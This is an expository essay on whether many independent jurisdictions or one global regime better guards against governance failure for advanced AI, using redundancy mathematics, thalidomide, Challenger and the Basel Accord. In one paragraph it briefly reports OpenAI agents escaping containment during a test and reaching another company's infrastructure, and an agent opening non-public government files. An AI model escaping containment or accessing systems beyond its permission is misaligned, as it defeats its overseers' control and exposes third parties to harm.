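# Many jurisdictions as a safeguard against failures of global governance

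## What a single point of governance failure is

Proposals for governing dangerous technology often call for one set of rules for the whole world. Scientists proposed this for nuclear weapons after 1945, and many people now propose it for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A smaller group of writers argues that a world of many independent governments is safer than a world under one, because governments fail, and when one of many fails, the others can limit the damage.

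A jurisdiction is a territory whose government can make and enforce its own rules. France is one, and so is California. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that California's AI law imposes binding duties, while the federal process under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. A global regime is a set of rules that binds every jurisdiction on some matter. It can come from a treaty, a world government or one power strong enough to impose its will on the rest. Some global regimes are narrow, such as the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that governs chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and little else. World government is at the broad end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines it as "all humankind united under one common political authority".

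Engineers call a component a single point of failure if its breakdown stops the whole system. Similarly, a single point of governance failure is an institution whose error or capture harms everyone under it because nothing outside it can compensate. If a national medicines agency wrongly rejects a good drug, patients in that country suffer, but doctors abroad go on prescribing it, researchers publish the results, some patients travel to get it, and the agency comes under pressure to reconsider. If the same agency had authority over the whole planet, none of these remedies would be available.

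Jurisdictional diversity would supply the remedies. It means having several jurisdictions whose rules differ and whose governments decide independently. A large number of states does not guarantee it. Almost two hundred states exist, yet António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, warned at a summit in Barbados in November 2026 that the capacity to weaponise AI lies with two countries and a limited number of companies, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). And if a hundred governments copy their AI law from one of those two countries, their rules all come from a single decision.

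Separation of powers inside a single state is not a form of jurisdictional diversity. Courts and legislatures can stop a bad rule or a would-be dictator, and often do. But they share a territory, an army and a constitution, so a group that seizes the state can then subdue them. They make the state less likely to fail, whereas outside jurisdictions can still help people after it has failed. Advocates of a world body usually promise to build checks into it. Such checks are well worth having, but they cannot help people once that body has failed.

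An episode from June 2026 suggests that competition between AI companies, which people also point to as protection, is a poor substitute for having many jurisdictions. The US government, concerned about a reported way round Anthropic's safeguards, directed the American developer to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, Biometric Update reports. Customers could presumably turn to Anthropic's American rivals, but only because the US government had not given the same order to those companies, which are subject to the same law.

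### How a regime can fail

Suppose the world's governments set up a World AI Licensing Agency. Nobody may train or sell a powerful AI model without its licence, and every government enforces its decisions.

First, the Agency might adopt a mistaken rule, meaning one made in good faith that turns out to do harm. For example, its scientists might design the best safety test they can and make passing it a condition of a licence, but the test misses one kind of hazard. Every developer in the world builds to pass that test, and no other regulator runs a different one, so the hazard can be in every licensed model at once. The rule could also be too cautious. Out of a reasonable fear of biological weapons, the Agency might refuse licences to models that design molecules, and the medicines those models would have found would remain undiscovered. This harm would be hard even to notice, because there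 would be no country with a different rule to compare against.

Capture is control of an institution by a group that uses it for its own ends. For example, the largest developers might lend the Agency its examiners, because hardly anyone else has the skill. The examiners could then clear their old employers' models in weeks and delay rivals' applications for years. This premise is realistic enough, since Chesterman (2026) observes in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review essay on global AI governance, that the leading companies increasingly control the technical decisions, infrastructure and expertise on which effective governance depends. Alternatively, a powerful government might pack the Agency's board and so decide which of its neighbours may have advanced AI. In both cases the rules may be excellent, so redrafting them would not help much.

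Finally, the Agency may be unable to correct itself. Someone discovers the flaw in the safety test, but an amendment needs the consent of nine-tenths of the member states, several of which profit from the current rule, and the officials who hear the complaint are the ones who wrote the test. This defect does no damage until something else goes wrong. Then a problem that could have lasted a year lasts a generation, or in the extreme case leads to lock-in, a state of affairs so stable that later generations cannot change it.

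If a mistaken rule does *c* of harm per year to each person under it, covers *n* people and lasts *t* years, the total harm is roughly *c* × *n* × *t*. A global regime makes *n* as large as it can be. Its opponents also claim, more contentiously, that it increases *t*, because foreign examples and pressure are a large part of why governments change course. A defender of the Agency can fairly reply that the formula omits *p*, the probability of adopting the bad rule, and that a well-staffed world body might make fewer mistakes than the average national ministry. But *p* would have to fall far enough to outweigh the rise in the other terms. A low *p* for honest mistakes also would not show that capture is unlikely, and a world agency is much more valuable to capture than a ministry.

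### Why people want one regime, and why others resist it

The main reason for wanting a global regime is that AI's harms cross borders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment during a test and reached the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a government health-statistics portal, though Biometric Update reports that a later review found no access to sensitive personal data. Nobody can recall a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, once they leave the developer's control. Strict rules therefore protect a country only partially while another country is lax, and companies can move to the lax one, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. Guterres warned in Barbados of a race to the bottom on safety standards,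 according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is an extreme version of this worry, in which some future invention may devastate civilisation unless governance becomes far stronger.

Many governments also lack the means to act alone. High-income countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents and low-income countries have six, according to UN figures in Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. A government without such a team can hardly form an independent judgement of one of the most advanced models, but a shared body could test models on its behalf. A shared body would also give more states a say. In 2024, as Chesterman recounts, the UN found that only the seven members of the G7 were party to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives,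 while about a hundred other states were party to none. Proposals for such a body often borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, the physics laboratory CERN, or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses evidence. These models would concentrate very different amounts of power, because nobody has to follow an expert panel when it is wrong, whereas a licensing agency's decisions are binding even when they are mistaken.

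Defenders of many jurisdictions can accept most of this. Their case rests on four claims, and the simplest is redundancy. When governments decide separately, one government's error leaves the others working, so for many kinds of risk a global disaster takes many failures rather than one. Another is experimentation, the claim that different rules in force at the same time produce evidence about which ones work. Matthijs Maas, whose book Chesterman reviews, sees this benefit in polycentric governance, in which many formally independent centres of decision take account of one another. Chesterman calls that a "very glass-half full analysis" at a time when the standing of international law is so low.

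The other two claims concern people more than policies. One is that people, knowledge and institutions can find refuge in another jurisdiction when their own goes wrong. In Edward Gibbon's account, the enemies of a Roman emperor had no such refuge. The last claim is that outside powers check tyranny, because a despot must reckon with rivals, exiles and the example of other countries. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that a world government would remove that pressure.

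One can accept some of these claims and reject others. A refuge needs only one decent jurisdiction that will let people in, while experimentation needs several whose governments are willing to learn from each other's results. None of the four helps much against a harm that one reckless jurisdiction can inflict on the entire planet, and such harms are the strongest argument for a global regime.

### Kant and the world-government debate

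This debate is much older than computers. In the early fourteenth century, Dante argued for a universal monarch because two equal rulers who disagree need a third, with wider authority, to judge between them. Thomas Hobbes justified the state by the misery of life without one, but he saw less need for a government over states, because rivalry between states does less harm to individuals. He thought leagues of states were lawful and useful for as long as they lasted. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed a permanent European congress whose members would jointly make war on any state that defied it. Jean-Jacques Rousseau admired the logic of the plan but doubted that anything short of a revolution could bring it about, in which case the plan might do more harm at once than it would prevent for ages.

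Immanuel Kant, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), preferred a federation of free states to a merger under one power that dominated the rest. He feared that such a universal monarchy would be both too strong and too weak. He argued that laws lose their force as a government's range grows, and that "a soulless despotism, after crushing the germs of goodness, will finally lapse into anarchy". Modern opponents of global regimes share his fear of a power that is too strong. Kant does not fully support their position, though, because he did not think every common authority had to be despotic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he kept a world republic of free and equal citizens as the ideal end of human history.

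The atomic bomb revived the question of world government. In 1946 Albert Einstein called for a world government with "the sole disposition of offensive weapons", and the United World Federalists, founded the next year, wanted to turn the United Nations into a universal federation. Critics replied that a world government was infeasible, undesirable or unnecessary. Kenneth Waltz warned that people would fight endless civil wars against a world tyranny, and Michael Walzer warned that a world government would erode the differences between cultures. John Rawls and most other liberal theorists thought that strong international institutions short of a world state could serve the same purposes, though this did not mean they defended the existing order of states.

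The safety case for many jurisdictions is about whether a single global authority is desirable, and it broadens the old objection to one. Waltz, like Kant, feared an oppressive power, but honest officials can also impose a mistaken rule that nobody is in a position to depart from. The old critics had in mind a state with an army, while most AI proposals are for something far smaller, so their warnings apply less strongly to an inspectorate than to a body that can coerce. That difference would shrink if AI became the main source of military and economic power, because an agency with sole control over who may build it would then be close to what Einstein proposed.

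### International AI governance in late 2026

As of late November 2026, no binding global regime for AI exists. Binding rules come from individual jurisdictions, such as the European Union with its AI Act.

The two leading AI powers have begun to talk about AI. In September Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump announced "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content or timing. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control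 of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. Before the meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX called for slower AI development, while Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted to press on. The same month, Trump gathered technology executives at the White House to accept what Mediafax calls a voluntary code of conduct. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes the accord as mainly self-regulation.

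Two further initiatives followed in November. On the 9th, governments and companies issued the Paris Call, which commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and requires developers to build ways of interrupting those models, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the text has no means of enforcement. By the 23rd, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. President Macron wants to give market access only to those who accept its principles, which would give the Call some of the force it lacks.

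At the summit in Barbados on the 23rd, Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). This is quite different from the invented Agency. The summit sought principles and methods that states could adapt to their own systems, not a treaty or binding rules, Mediafax reports. The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, wanted more independence for small states and agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency.

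Twenty-nine countries signed a new treaty in Shanghai in July to found a World AI Cooperation Organization (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). The number of signatories has since reached 38, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). The organization's tasks are to exchange experience and technology, coordinate national strategies and run joint projects. They do not include licensing models. The UN General Assembly plans an informal meeting on AI for 15 December and a second Global Dialogue on AI Governance for May 2027. Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

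That opposition could soften quickly after a disaster. Chesterman points out that major changes in global institutions have tended to need a crisis: the League of Nations grew out of the First World War, the United Nations out of the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency out of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If a global regime for AI arrived the same way, frightened people would write it in a hurry, and they would be more likely than most to write a mistaken rule and forget to include a procedure for repealing it.

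## Redundancy and how risk depends on the number of jurisdictions

Splitting the world into ten jurisdictions instead of one makes some disasters almost impossible and others much more likely, depending on how one government's failure affects the people under the other nine.

### Weakest-link, best-shot and contained risks

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that the amount of a public good sometimes depends on the smallest contribution and sometimes on the largest. Public goods are goods that a whole community enjoys, whoever pays for them, and economists had usually assumed that their amount was the sum of everybody's contributions. On a low island where each landowner builds the dyke along his own stretch of shore, the sea comes in over the lowest dyke, however high the others are. When several laboratories look for the same vaccine, the most successful one can supply everybody,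 even if the others find nothing.

Government failures fall into similar categories. A weakest-link risk harms everyone as soon as one jurisdiction fails. If nine governments police their laboratories perfectly and the tenth lets an engineered virus escape, the pandemic reaches all ten. A best-shot risk becomes a global disaster only if every jurisdiction fails. Even if nine governments back useless vaccines or forbid trials once the pandemic has begun, the tenth could still approve a vaccine that works and export it.

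A contained risk harms only the jurisdiction that failed. A government that bans a good tutoring program deprives only its own pupils. The program's success in other countries does not directly help them in the way that a vaccine developed abroad would.

One technology can pose all of these risks. If a company publishes the weights of an AI model that can design pathogens, the country whose law allowed it has exposed the whole world. If a government uses the same model to censor its own newspapers, the harm stays within that country, at least at first. A worldwide and permanent tyranny would have to subdue every jurisdiction, which makes it a best-shot risk. So it makes little sense to ask whether AI in general calls for one regime or many.

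### The chance that all fail and the chance that one fails

Suppose there are *n* jurisdictions, each with probability *p* of failing over some period, say a decade. Suppose also that the failures are independent, so that learning of one would not change the estimated probability of the others. Then two given jurisdictions both fail with probability *p* × *p*, and all *n* fail with probability *p*ⁿ. Each jurisdiction succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that at least one fails is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

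A best-shot disaster has probability *p*ⁿ, and a weakest-link disaster has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *n* is 1, both probabilities equal *p*. The table uses *p* = 10%.

| Jurisdictions | All fail (best-shot disaster) | At least one fails (weakest-link disaster) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 19% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 41% |
| 10 | 1 in ten billion | 65% |

The figure of one in ten billion assumes that the governments fail independently. A 1% chance of a shared cause that brings down all ten would make the true figure a hundred million times larger. But redundancy still clearly reduces the risk, and the effect is large compared with any plausible difference in competence. Against a best-shot risk, ten governments that each failed independently 79% of the time would be no more likely to all fail than a single regime that failed 10% of the time.

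For weakest-link risks, a single regime is much safer than ten jurisdictions that are each as reliable as it is. If each jurisdiction has an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 65%, so a single regime could be six times as likely to fail as a typical jurisdiction and still be safer. To match a single regime that fails 10% of the time, each of the ten would have to lower its failure rate to about 1%. The risk also depends on which jurisdictions join. Adding an eleventh that fails 90% of the time slightly lowers the chance that all fail, but raises the chance that at least one fails from 65% to 97%.

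The political scientist Martin Landau brought this kind of reasoning into public administration in 1969. He took it from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had proved that a reliable machine can be built from unreliable parts if it has enough spares. In passages quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), Landau stressed that this could cost little, since each added part multiplies the reliability of the whole. Jonathan Bendor, who wrote a book on redundancy in government, used car brakes as an example in an extract included in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. If each brake circuit fails one time in ten, independently of the others, two circuits will both fail one time in a hundred, and three will all fail one time in a thousand.

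Landau was arguing against administrators who regarded duplication as waste and wanted exactly one agency for each job. He argued that an organisation with the "absolutely minimal number of parts" has no way to detect its own errors. *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), a post on the Pentagon procurement blog Acquisition Talk, quotes this passage and gives rocket launches as an example. The US Defense Department was paying United Launch Alliance more than $400 million per launch on average, and nobody could be sure this was too much until SpaceX launched rockets for under $100 million each.

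The same blog describes the opposite case, known as O-ring theory after the part that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. If a production process has a hundred steps, each 99% reliable, and a failure at any step ruins the product, the process succeeds only 36.6% of the time. This is the weakest-link formula again. Landau's advice to duplicate works for brakes because one working circuit can stop the car, but it would be bad advice for a chain, which fails if any link breaks.

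### Contained risks and the case of thalidomide

Most of what governments regulate, from buildings to medicines, carries mainly contained risks. For these risks, the number of jurisdictions does not change the expected harm. Suppose any given regime has a probability *p* of adopting a mistaken rule, which would do a total harm *H* if it applied to the whole world. Under one regime the expected harm is *p* × *H*. If *n* jurisdictions of equal size decide separately, each has an expected harm of *p* × *H*/*n*, and these add up to *p* × *H* again.

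Adding jurisdictions changes how the harm is distributed. With *p* at 10%, one regime has a 90% chance of harming nobody and a 10% chance of harming everybody. Ten jurisdictions have only a 35% chance of harming nobody, and the most likely result is that exactly one of them suffers, but the chance of universal harm is one in ten billion. The standard deviation of the share of humanity harmed falls from 30 percentage points to 9.5, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*.

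The sedative thalidomide is an example. The West German company Grünenthal began selling it in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects, most visibly missing or shortened limbs, in more than ten thousand children. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, found the safety data inadequate and kept asking the American licensee for more. She was still withholding approval when Grünenthal withdrew the drug in November 1961. The United States had fewer than twenty known cases, chiefly from samples the licensee had given to doctors.

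Having many regulators protected only part of the world from thalidomide. Thousands more children would have escaped injury if Kelsey's decision had applied in every country, but American children would have been injured too if West Germany's had. In 1960 nobody knew which regulator was right, so someone choosing between one regulator and many would have faced the same expected number of injured children either way.

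The distribution of harm matters partly because universal harm leaves no unharmed country to help the others. If harm to everyone is more than ten times as bad as harm to a tenth of humanity, many jurisdictions are better even for contained risks. If it is exactly ten times as bad, the number of jurisdictions makes no difference for those risks.

Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, gives a more general version of this argument. He imagines a society's wealth divided among investment managers whose abilities vary and can be judged only imperfectly in advance. Giving all the money to one manager yields the same average return as dividing it among many, but the return is more volatile because it depends on one person's ability. By the same reasoning, Sah argues, societies that concentrate authority in few hands will vary more in quality. A centralised country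 may get a leader like Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore or one like Idi Amin of Uganda.

This volatility matters more because good and bad periods may not cancel out, which Sah attributes to ruin being hard to reverse in some cases. When a country's credit collapses, for example, projects stop half-built and borrowing stays expensive for years. If performance drops steeply below some threshold, one bad dictator can push a society under it within a few periods, and good successors will then do worse than they otherwise would have.

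Sah considers two traditional arguments for centralisation. The first is that a single authority can coordinate and exploit economies of scale, which was a main technical argument for collectivising Soviet farms. He grants that such gains exist, but adds that coordination needs communication, which is slow and prone to error. The second is that a society with few rulers will choose them more carefully, as imperial China did with its examinations. He replies that candidates eventually learn to train for the examination, and that nobody can foresee which abilities the future will require. A larger and more varied group of decision-makers gives some protection against choosing the wrong kind of person.

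As evidence, Sah points to developing countries after 1945. Most had highly centralised governments, and all but a handful did badly. Admirers of strong government cite two of the exceptions, South Korea and Singapore. The pattern fits Sah's account, but it also fits the simpler view that dictatorship is bad for growth on average, and Sah does not claim that average growth is the same with and without dictatorship.

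One can extend the argument from rulers within a society to governments within the world, but it then supports national independence less than it may seem to. Sah measures centralisation by how many people share authority. Ten dictatorships have ten such people, while a world federation with a parliament, courts and strong provinces could have thousands. On his reasoning, the federation would perform more steadily than the ten dictatorships, though it would still be a single point of governance failure.

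### Wrongful approval and wrongful refusal

So far this section has considered only one kind of failure, but a regulator can err either by letting something harmful through or by keeping something useful out. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann 1993) extended Landau's theory to cover both errors and applied it to NASA before and after the 1986 accident. If NASA adds an inspector who can stop a launch, fatal launches become rarer but needless delays become more common. Adding an office that can authorise a launch after another has refused has the opposite effect. *Redundancy* (Bednar 2012) describes a similar problem in federations, where safeguards against member governments breaking the rules may lead to punishment too often or too rarely.

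In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of arranging a pair of fallible evaluators. In what they called a polyarchy, a project that one evaluator rejects can go to the other, and it proceeds if either approves. In a hierarchy, it needs the approval of both. If each evaluator approves a given project with probability *p*, the polyarchy accepts it with probability *p*(2 − *p*) and the hierarchy with probability *p*². The polyarchy's probability is higher by 2*p*(1 − *p*), unless the evaluators are always right or always wrong. So a polyarchy accepts more good projects than a hierarchy does, but also more bad ones.

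Suppose each evaluator independently approves 90% of good projects and 10% of bad ones. In a polyarchy, where one approval is enough, two evaluators pass 99% of the good projects and 19% of the bad. In a hierarchy, where every evaluator must approve, they pass 81% of the good and 1% of the bad. Ten evaluators in a polyarchy pass almost all the good projects, but also 65% of the bad ones. Ten in a hierarchy reject 65% of the good projects, and a bad project has a one in ten billion chance of approval.

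Which is better depends on what is at stake. Sah and Stiglitz found that if good and bad projects are equally common, and a good one gains as much as a bad one loses, a polyarchy earns more than a hierarchy whenever an evaluator's chances of approving a good project and a bad one add up to less than 100%. This means that giving rejected projects a second chance works better when evaluators are strict, and requiring a second approval works better when they are lax. Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions favouring polyarchy were more plausible. Sah later gave the example of photocopying. Almost every major office-equipment company failed to see its market potential, but it needed only one company, Xerox, to see it.

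However, a failed photocopier would have ruined only its investors, while some AI projects could do far more damage. Under the formula in the 1984 paper, with the 90% and 10% figures, two evaluators do better in a polyarchy than in a hierarchy only if approving every project unseen would be profitable on average. It plainly would not be profitable if even one project in a thousand could kill millions of people.

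The risk also depends on whether one jurisdiction's approval releases a project everywhere. A government can approve a medicine for its own patients without exposing patients abroad, but if it permits a company to publish a model's weights, it in effect approves them for the whole world. Independent governments then form a polyarchy whether they want to or not, and the boldest or most mistaken of them decides for the rest. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse.

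### Five approvals out of ten

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, studied a middle way between letting anyone approve and requiring everyone to agree, in which a committee of *n* members accepts a project if at least *k* of them approve. The chance that a project passes is the sum of the probabilities of getting exactly *k* approvals, exactly *k* + 1, and so on up to *n*. Suppose that ten governments with the same abilities as the evaluators above vote on each project, and that five approvals suffice.

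| Rule | A bad project passes | A good project is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator decides | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of ten can approve | 65% | 1 in ten billion |
| Five of ten must approve | 0.16% | 0.015% |
| All ten must approve | 1 in ten billion | 65% |

The five-vote rule nearly eliminates both errors, because at least five governments have to make the same mistake to pass a bad project, and at least six to block a good one. Under either extreme rule, one mistaken government is enough to cause one of the two errors. The five-vote rule works this well only because the governments judge separately.

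According to Sah, the best threshold is the smallest number of approvals at which a project has a positive expected value, given the votes. In this example, a good project is nine times as likely as a bad one to win any given vote, so each approval multiplies the odds that the project is good by nine and each refusal divides them by nine. If good and bad projects are initially equally common, a five-five split leaves the odds even, six approvals against four refusals make them 81 to 1, and seven against three make them 6,561 to 1.

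If a bad project does a thousand times as much harm as a good one does good, the governments should require odds better than 1,000 to 1 that a project is good, which takes seven approvals. That rule lets a bad project through about once in 110,000 attempts and blocks only 1.3% of good projects. So even a very large asymmetry between harms and benefits does not justify giving every government a veto, provided that the estimates of the governments' error rates are roughly right, which they may not be for a technology without precedent.

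This is a serious challenge to the case for many jurisdictions, and it also applies to contained risks. If ten governments license medicines separately and each wrongly approves 10% of the bad ones, a bad medicine reaches on average 10% of the world's patients. If they vote instead, the figure falls to 0.16%, because the vote combines information from all ten judgements.

But a vote needs a body to hold it, and the result has to bind the governments that lost, which makes that body a global regime. A group that controls five of the ten seats can approve any project, and with six it can block any project. It may not need the seats if it controls the secretariat that decides which projects come to a vote, what evidence the members see and who enforces the result. Adding more members would lower the 0.16% further but would not reduce the risk from a captured secretariat.

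For contained risks, governments could get most of the benefit without this danger by publishing their assessments and each applying the five-out-of-ten rule for itself. A group that captured one government could make that country ignore the count, but the other nine would still follow it. Assessors would still have to reach their own conclusions before reading each other's. Voluntary counting is not enough for a project whose effects nobody can confine, because one government that ignores the result can expose everyone to them. The choice is then between a binding vote that somebody might capture and a 65% chance that at least one government approves a bad project by honest mistake. Fear of capture probably does not justify accepting that chance unless capture is both likely and very hard to reverse.

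### How backups can cause accidents

Some safety researchers are critical of redundancy. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards at American nuclear sites, which many experts wanted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, could make the sites less secure. He named three ways redundancy can reduce safety: a backup can itself cause an accident, people can shirk because others are doing the same job, and people can take greater risks because they feel protected.

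Sagan uses aircraft engines as an example of a backup that can cause accidents. An extra engine can keep a plane in the air when the others stop, but it can also explode and destroy them. In an extract reprinted by Farnam Street, Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines in this way. If we also assume, unrealistically, that each engine fails one time in ten, the chance of losing the plane is 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three, so two engines are safest. Boeing used this type of analysis when it decided that two engines would make its 777 safer than three or more.

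The same calculation applies to jurisdictions, and it links the best-shot and weakest-link cases. Let *s* be the share of government failures that spread to the whole world. A global disaster happens if any failure spreads, or if all the governments fail separately, so its probability is 1 − (1 − *sp*)ⁿ + ((1 − *s*)*p*)ⁿ. With ten jurisdictions, *p* at 10% and Sagan's 40% for *s*, this comes to 34%, more than three times the risk under a single regime. The two risks are equal when *s* is a little over 10%. As a rule of thumb, *n* jurisdictions are safer than one only if fewer than about one failure in *n* spreads. Most mistakes about medicines or school policy easily meet this condition, but mistakes about engineered viruses probably do not. For advanced AI, people disagree far more about *s* than about the value of redundancy.

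Hiring more guards for a nuclear site can make it less safe, because any of them could be working for terrorists. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a government that hires guards whenever it sees security fall short. Hiring restored security to the desired level when there were no infiltrators. When there were infiltrators and the capacity to supervise guards did not increase, security rose for a while, then fell, and the government responded by hiring even more guards. According to Ghaffarzadegan, Sagan's critics included Yellman, who believed he overstated the pitfalls of redundancy, and Apostolakis, who doubted that an extra guard counts as a redundant component, since one guard may be unable to do the whole job alone. Similarly, an additional jurisdiction is not a backup if its government cannot evaluate an advanced model.

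Redundancy can lead people to shirk because, unlike brakes, they know that they have a backup. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently had switches installed upside down although more than a hundred people had reviewed it. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng 2005) uses a formal model to show that adding redundancy can make a system less reliable because of free riding. A health ministry might likewise skip its own tests because it expects the Americans and Europeans to do theirs.

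Governments have the most reason to shirk when one government's success is enough to protect everyone. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this in the laboratory. Theory predicted that people would free-ride most when only the largest contribution counted and least when only the smallest did, since nobody else can make up for the smallest contribution. The experiments strongly confirmed this. Fortunately, best-shot risks, where one success is enough, also leave the most room for shirking. If shirking raised each of ten governments' failure rates from 10% to 50%, all ten would still fail together only about one time in a thousand, as long as they failed independently. For a contained risk, where each government's failure harms only its own jurisdiction, the same increase would multiply the expected harm by five.

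Sagan's last mechanism is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more chances. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, this did not make security backfire by itself, but it left the system more exposed to infiltrators. Sagan sees overcompensation in the decision to launch Challenger. The joint that failed had two rubber seals, the second a backup in case the first leaked. The night before the launch, managers at Thiokol, which built the booster, at first wanted to wait for warmer weather, but they changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold stiffened both seals. A government might likewise permit a risky AI experiment, or try out a harsh emergency law, because it expects the rest of the world to still be there if things go wrong.

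## Independence and the causes that make governments fail together

A common-cause failure occurs when several supposedly independent units fail for one shared reason, as when cold stiffened both of Challenger's seals. Governments can fail this way too. If ten health ministries approve the same harmful drug because they all relied on the same flawed trial, they have made one mistake, not ten independent ones. Even if only a small share of failures have a common cause, they remove most of the protection that many jurisdictions seem to offer.

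### What a small shared cause does to the odds

Suppose again that each jurisdiction has a roughly 10% chance of failing over a decade, but that a tenth of this risk comes from a shared cause that would make them all fail. The shared cause then has probability *c* = 1%, and each jurisdiction has probability *q* = 9% of failing for reasons of its own. All *n* jurisdictions fail with probability *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ, and at least one fails with probability 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

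| Jurisdictions | All fail (best-shot disaster) | At least one fails (weakest-link disaster) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8% | 18% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 38% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 61% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 99.99% |

Adding jurisdictions shrinks *q*ⁿ almost to zero but does not affect *c*, so the chance that all of them fail stays at about 1% whether there are ten or a hundred. Ten fully independent governments would all fail only once in ten billion cases, but ten with this much in common protect the world no better than two independent ones would. Once there are about five, making them more independent does far more good than adding others, and adding others makes a weakest-link disaster almost certain.

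Redundancy still helps against a best-shot risk. These ten governments are ten times safer than a single regime that fails 10% of the time, and they would still be about twice as safe if half of each government's risk came from the shared cause. But a single regime could now plausibly be competent enough to outweigh that advantage, which it could not when failures were independent. Even with the smaller shared risk, a world agency that failed less than 1% of the time would be safer than any number of such governments.

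Shared causes of failure also weaken the main alternative, a binding vote among governments. If governments judge independently, a bad project has a 0.16% chance of winning five approvals out of ten. If there is a 1% chance that all ten overlook the same flaw, that figure rises to about 1.1%. But shared causes reduce weakest-link risks, because when failures coincide, more decades pass without any. The chance that at least one of ten governments fails in a decade is 65% if their failures are independent, 61% if a tenth of the risk is shared and 43% if half is.

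Nobody can estimate *c* from the ordinary record of government mistakes, because a shared cause with a 1% chance per decade appears only about once in a thousand years. Until it does, governments fail separately and look independent. The best anyone can do is look for mechanisms that might make them fail together.

### How the Basel Accord aligned the world's banks

Common rules are one such mechanism, and banking has a well-documented case. A bank's capital, roughly the owners' stake, absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. In 1988 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors, agreed on how much capital international banks should hold. The basic requirement was 8% of a bank's assets, but the Committee weighted each type of asset by its supposed credit risk. Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic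 Risk Regulation*, works out what this meant for a bank with $1,000 to invest.

| Use of $1,000 | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Loan to a business | 100% | $80 |
| Mortgage loan to a homeowner | 50% | $40 |
| Investment-grade mortgage securities | 20% | $16 |
| US Treasury note | 0% | None |

Mortgage securities are claims on the payments from a pool of home loans, and "investment-grade" means rating agencies consider them unlikely to default. The $40 of capital a bank needed for a $1,000 mortgage was enough for $2,500 of these securities. Since capital is expensive for shareholders, banks in every country that followed the accord had the same reason to buy them.

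The low weight for mortgages was defensible in the 1980s, when borrowers had good credit and their homes were worth much more than their loans. By the mid-2000s, lenders were also making subprime mortgages, which went to people with poor credit and relied on house prices continuing to rise. Rating agencies gave securities built on these loans investment-grade ratings too, so banks still needed only $16 of capital even though the risk was far higher.

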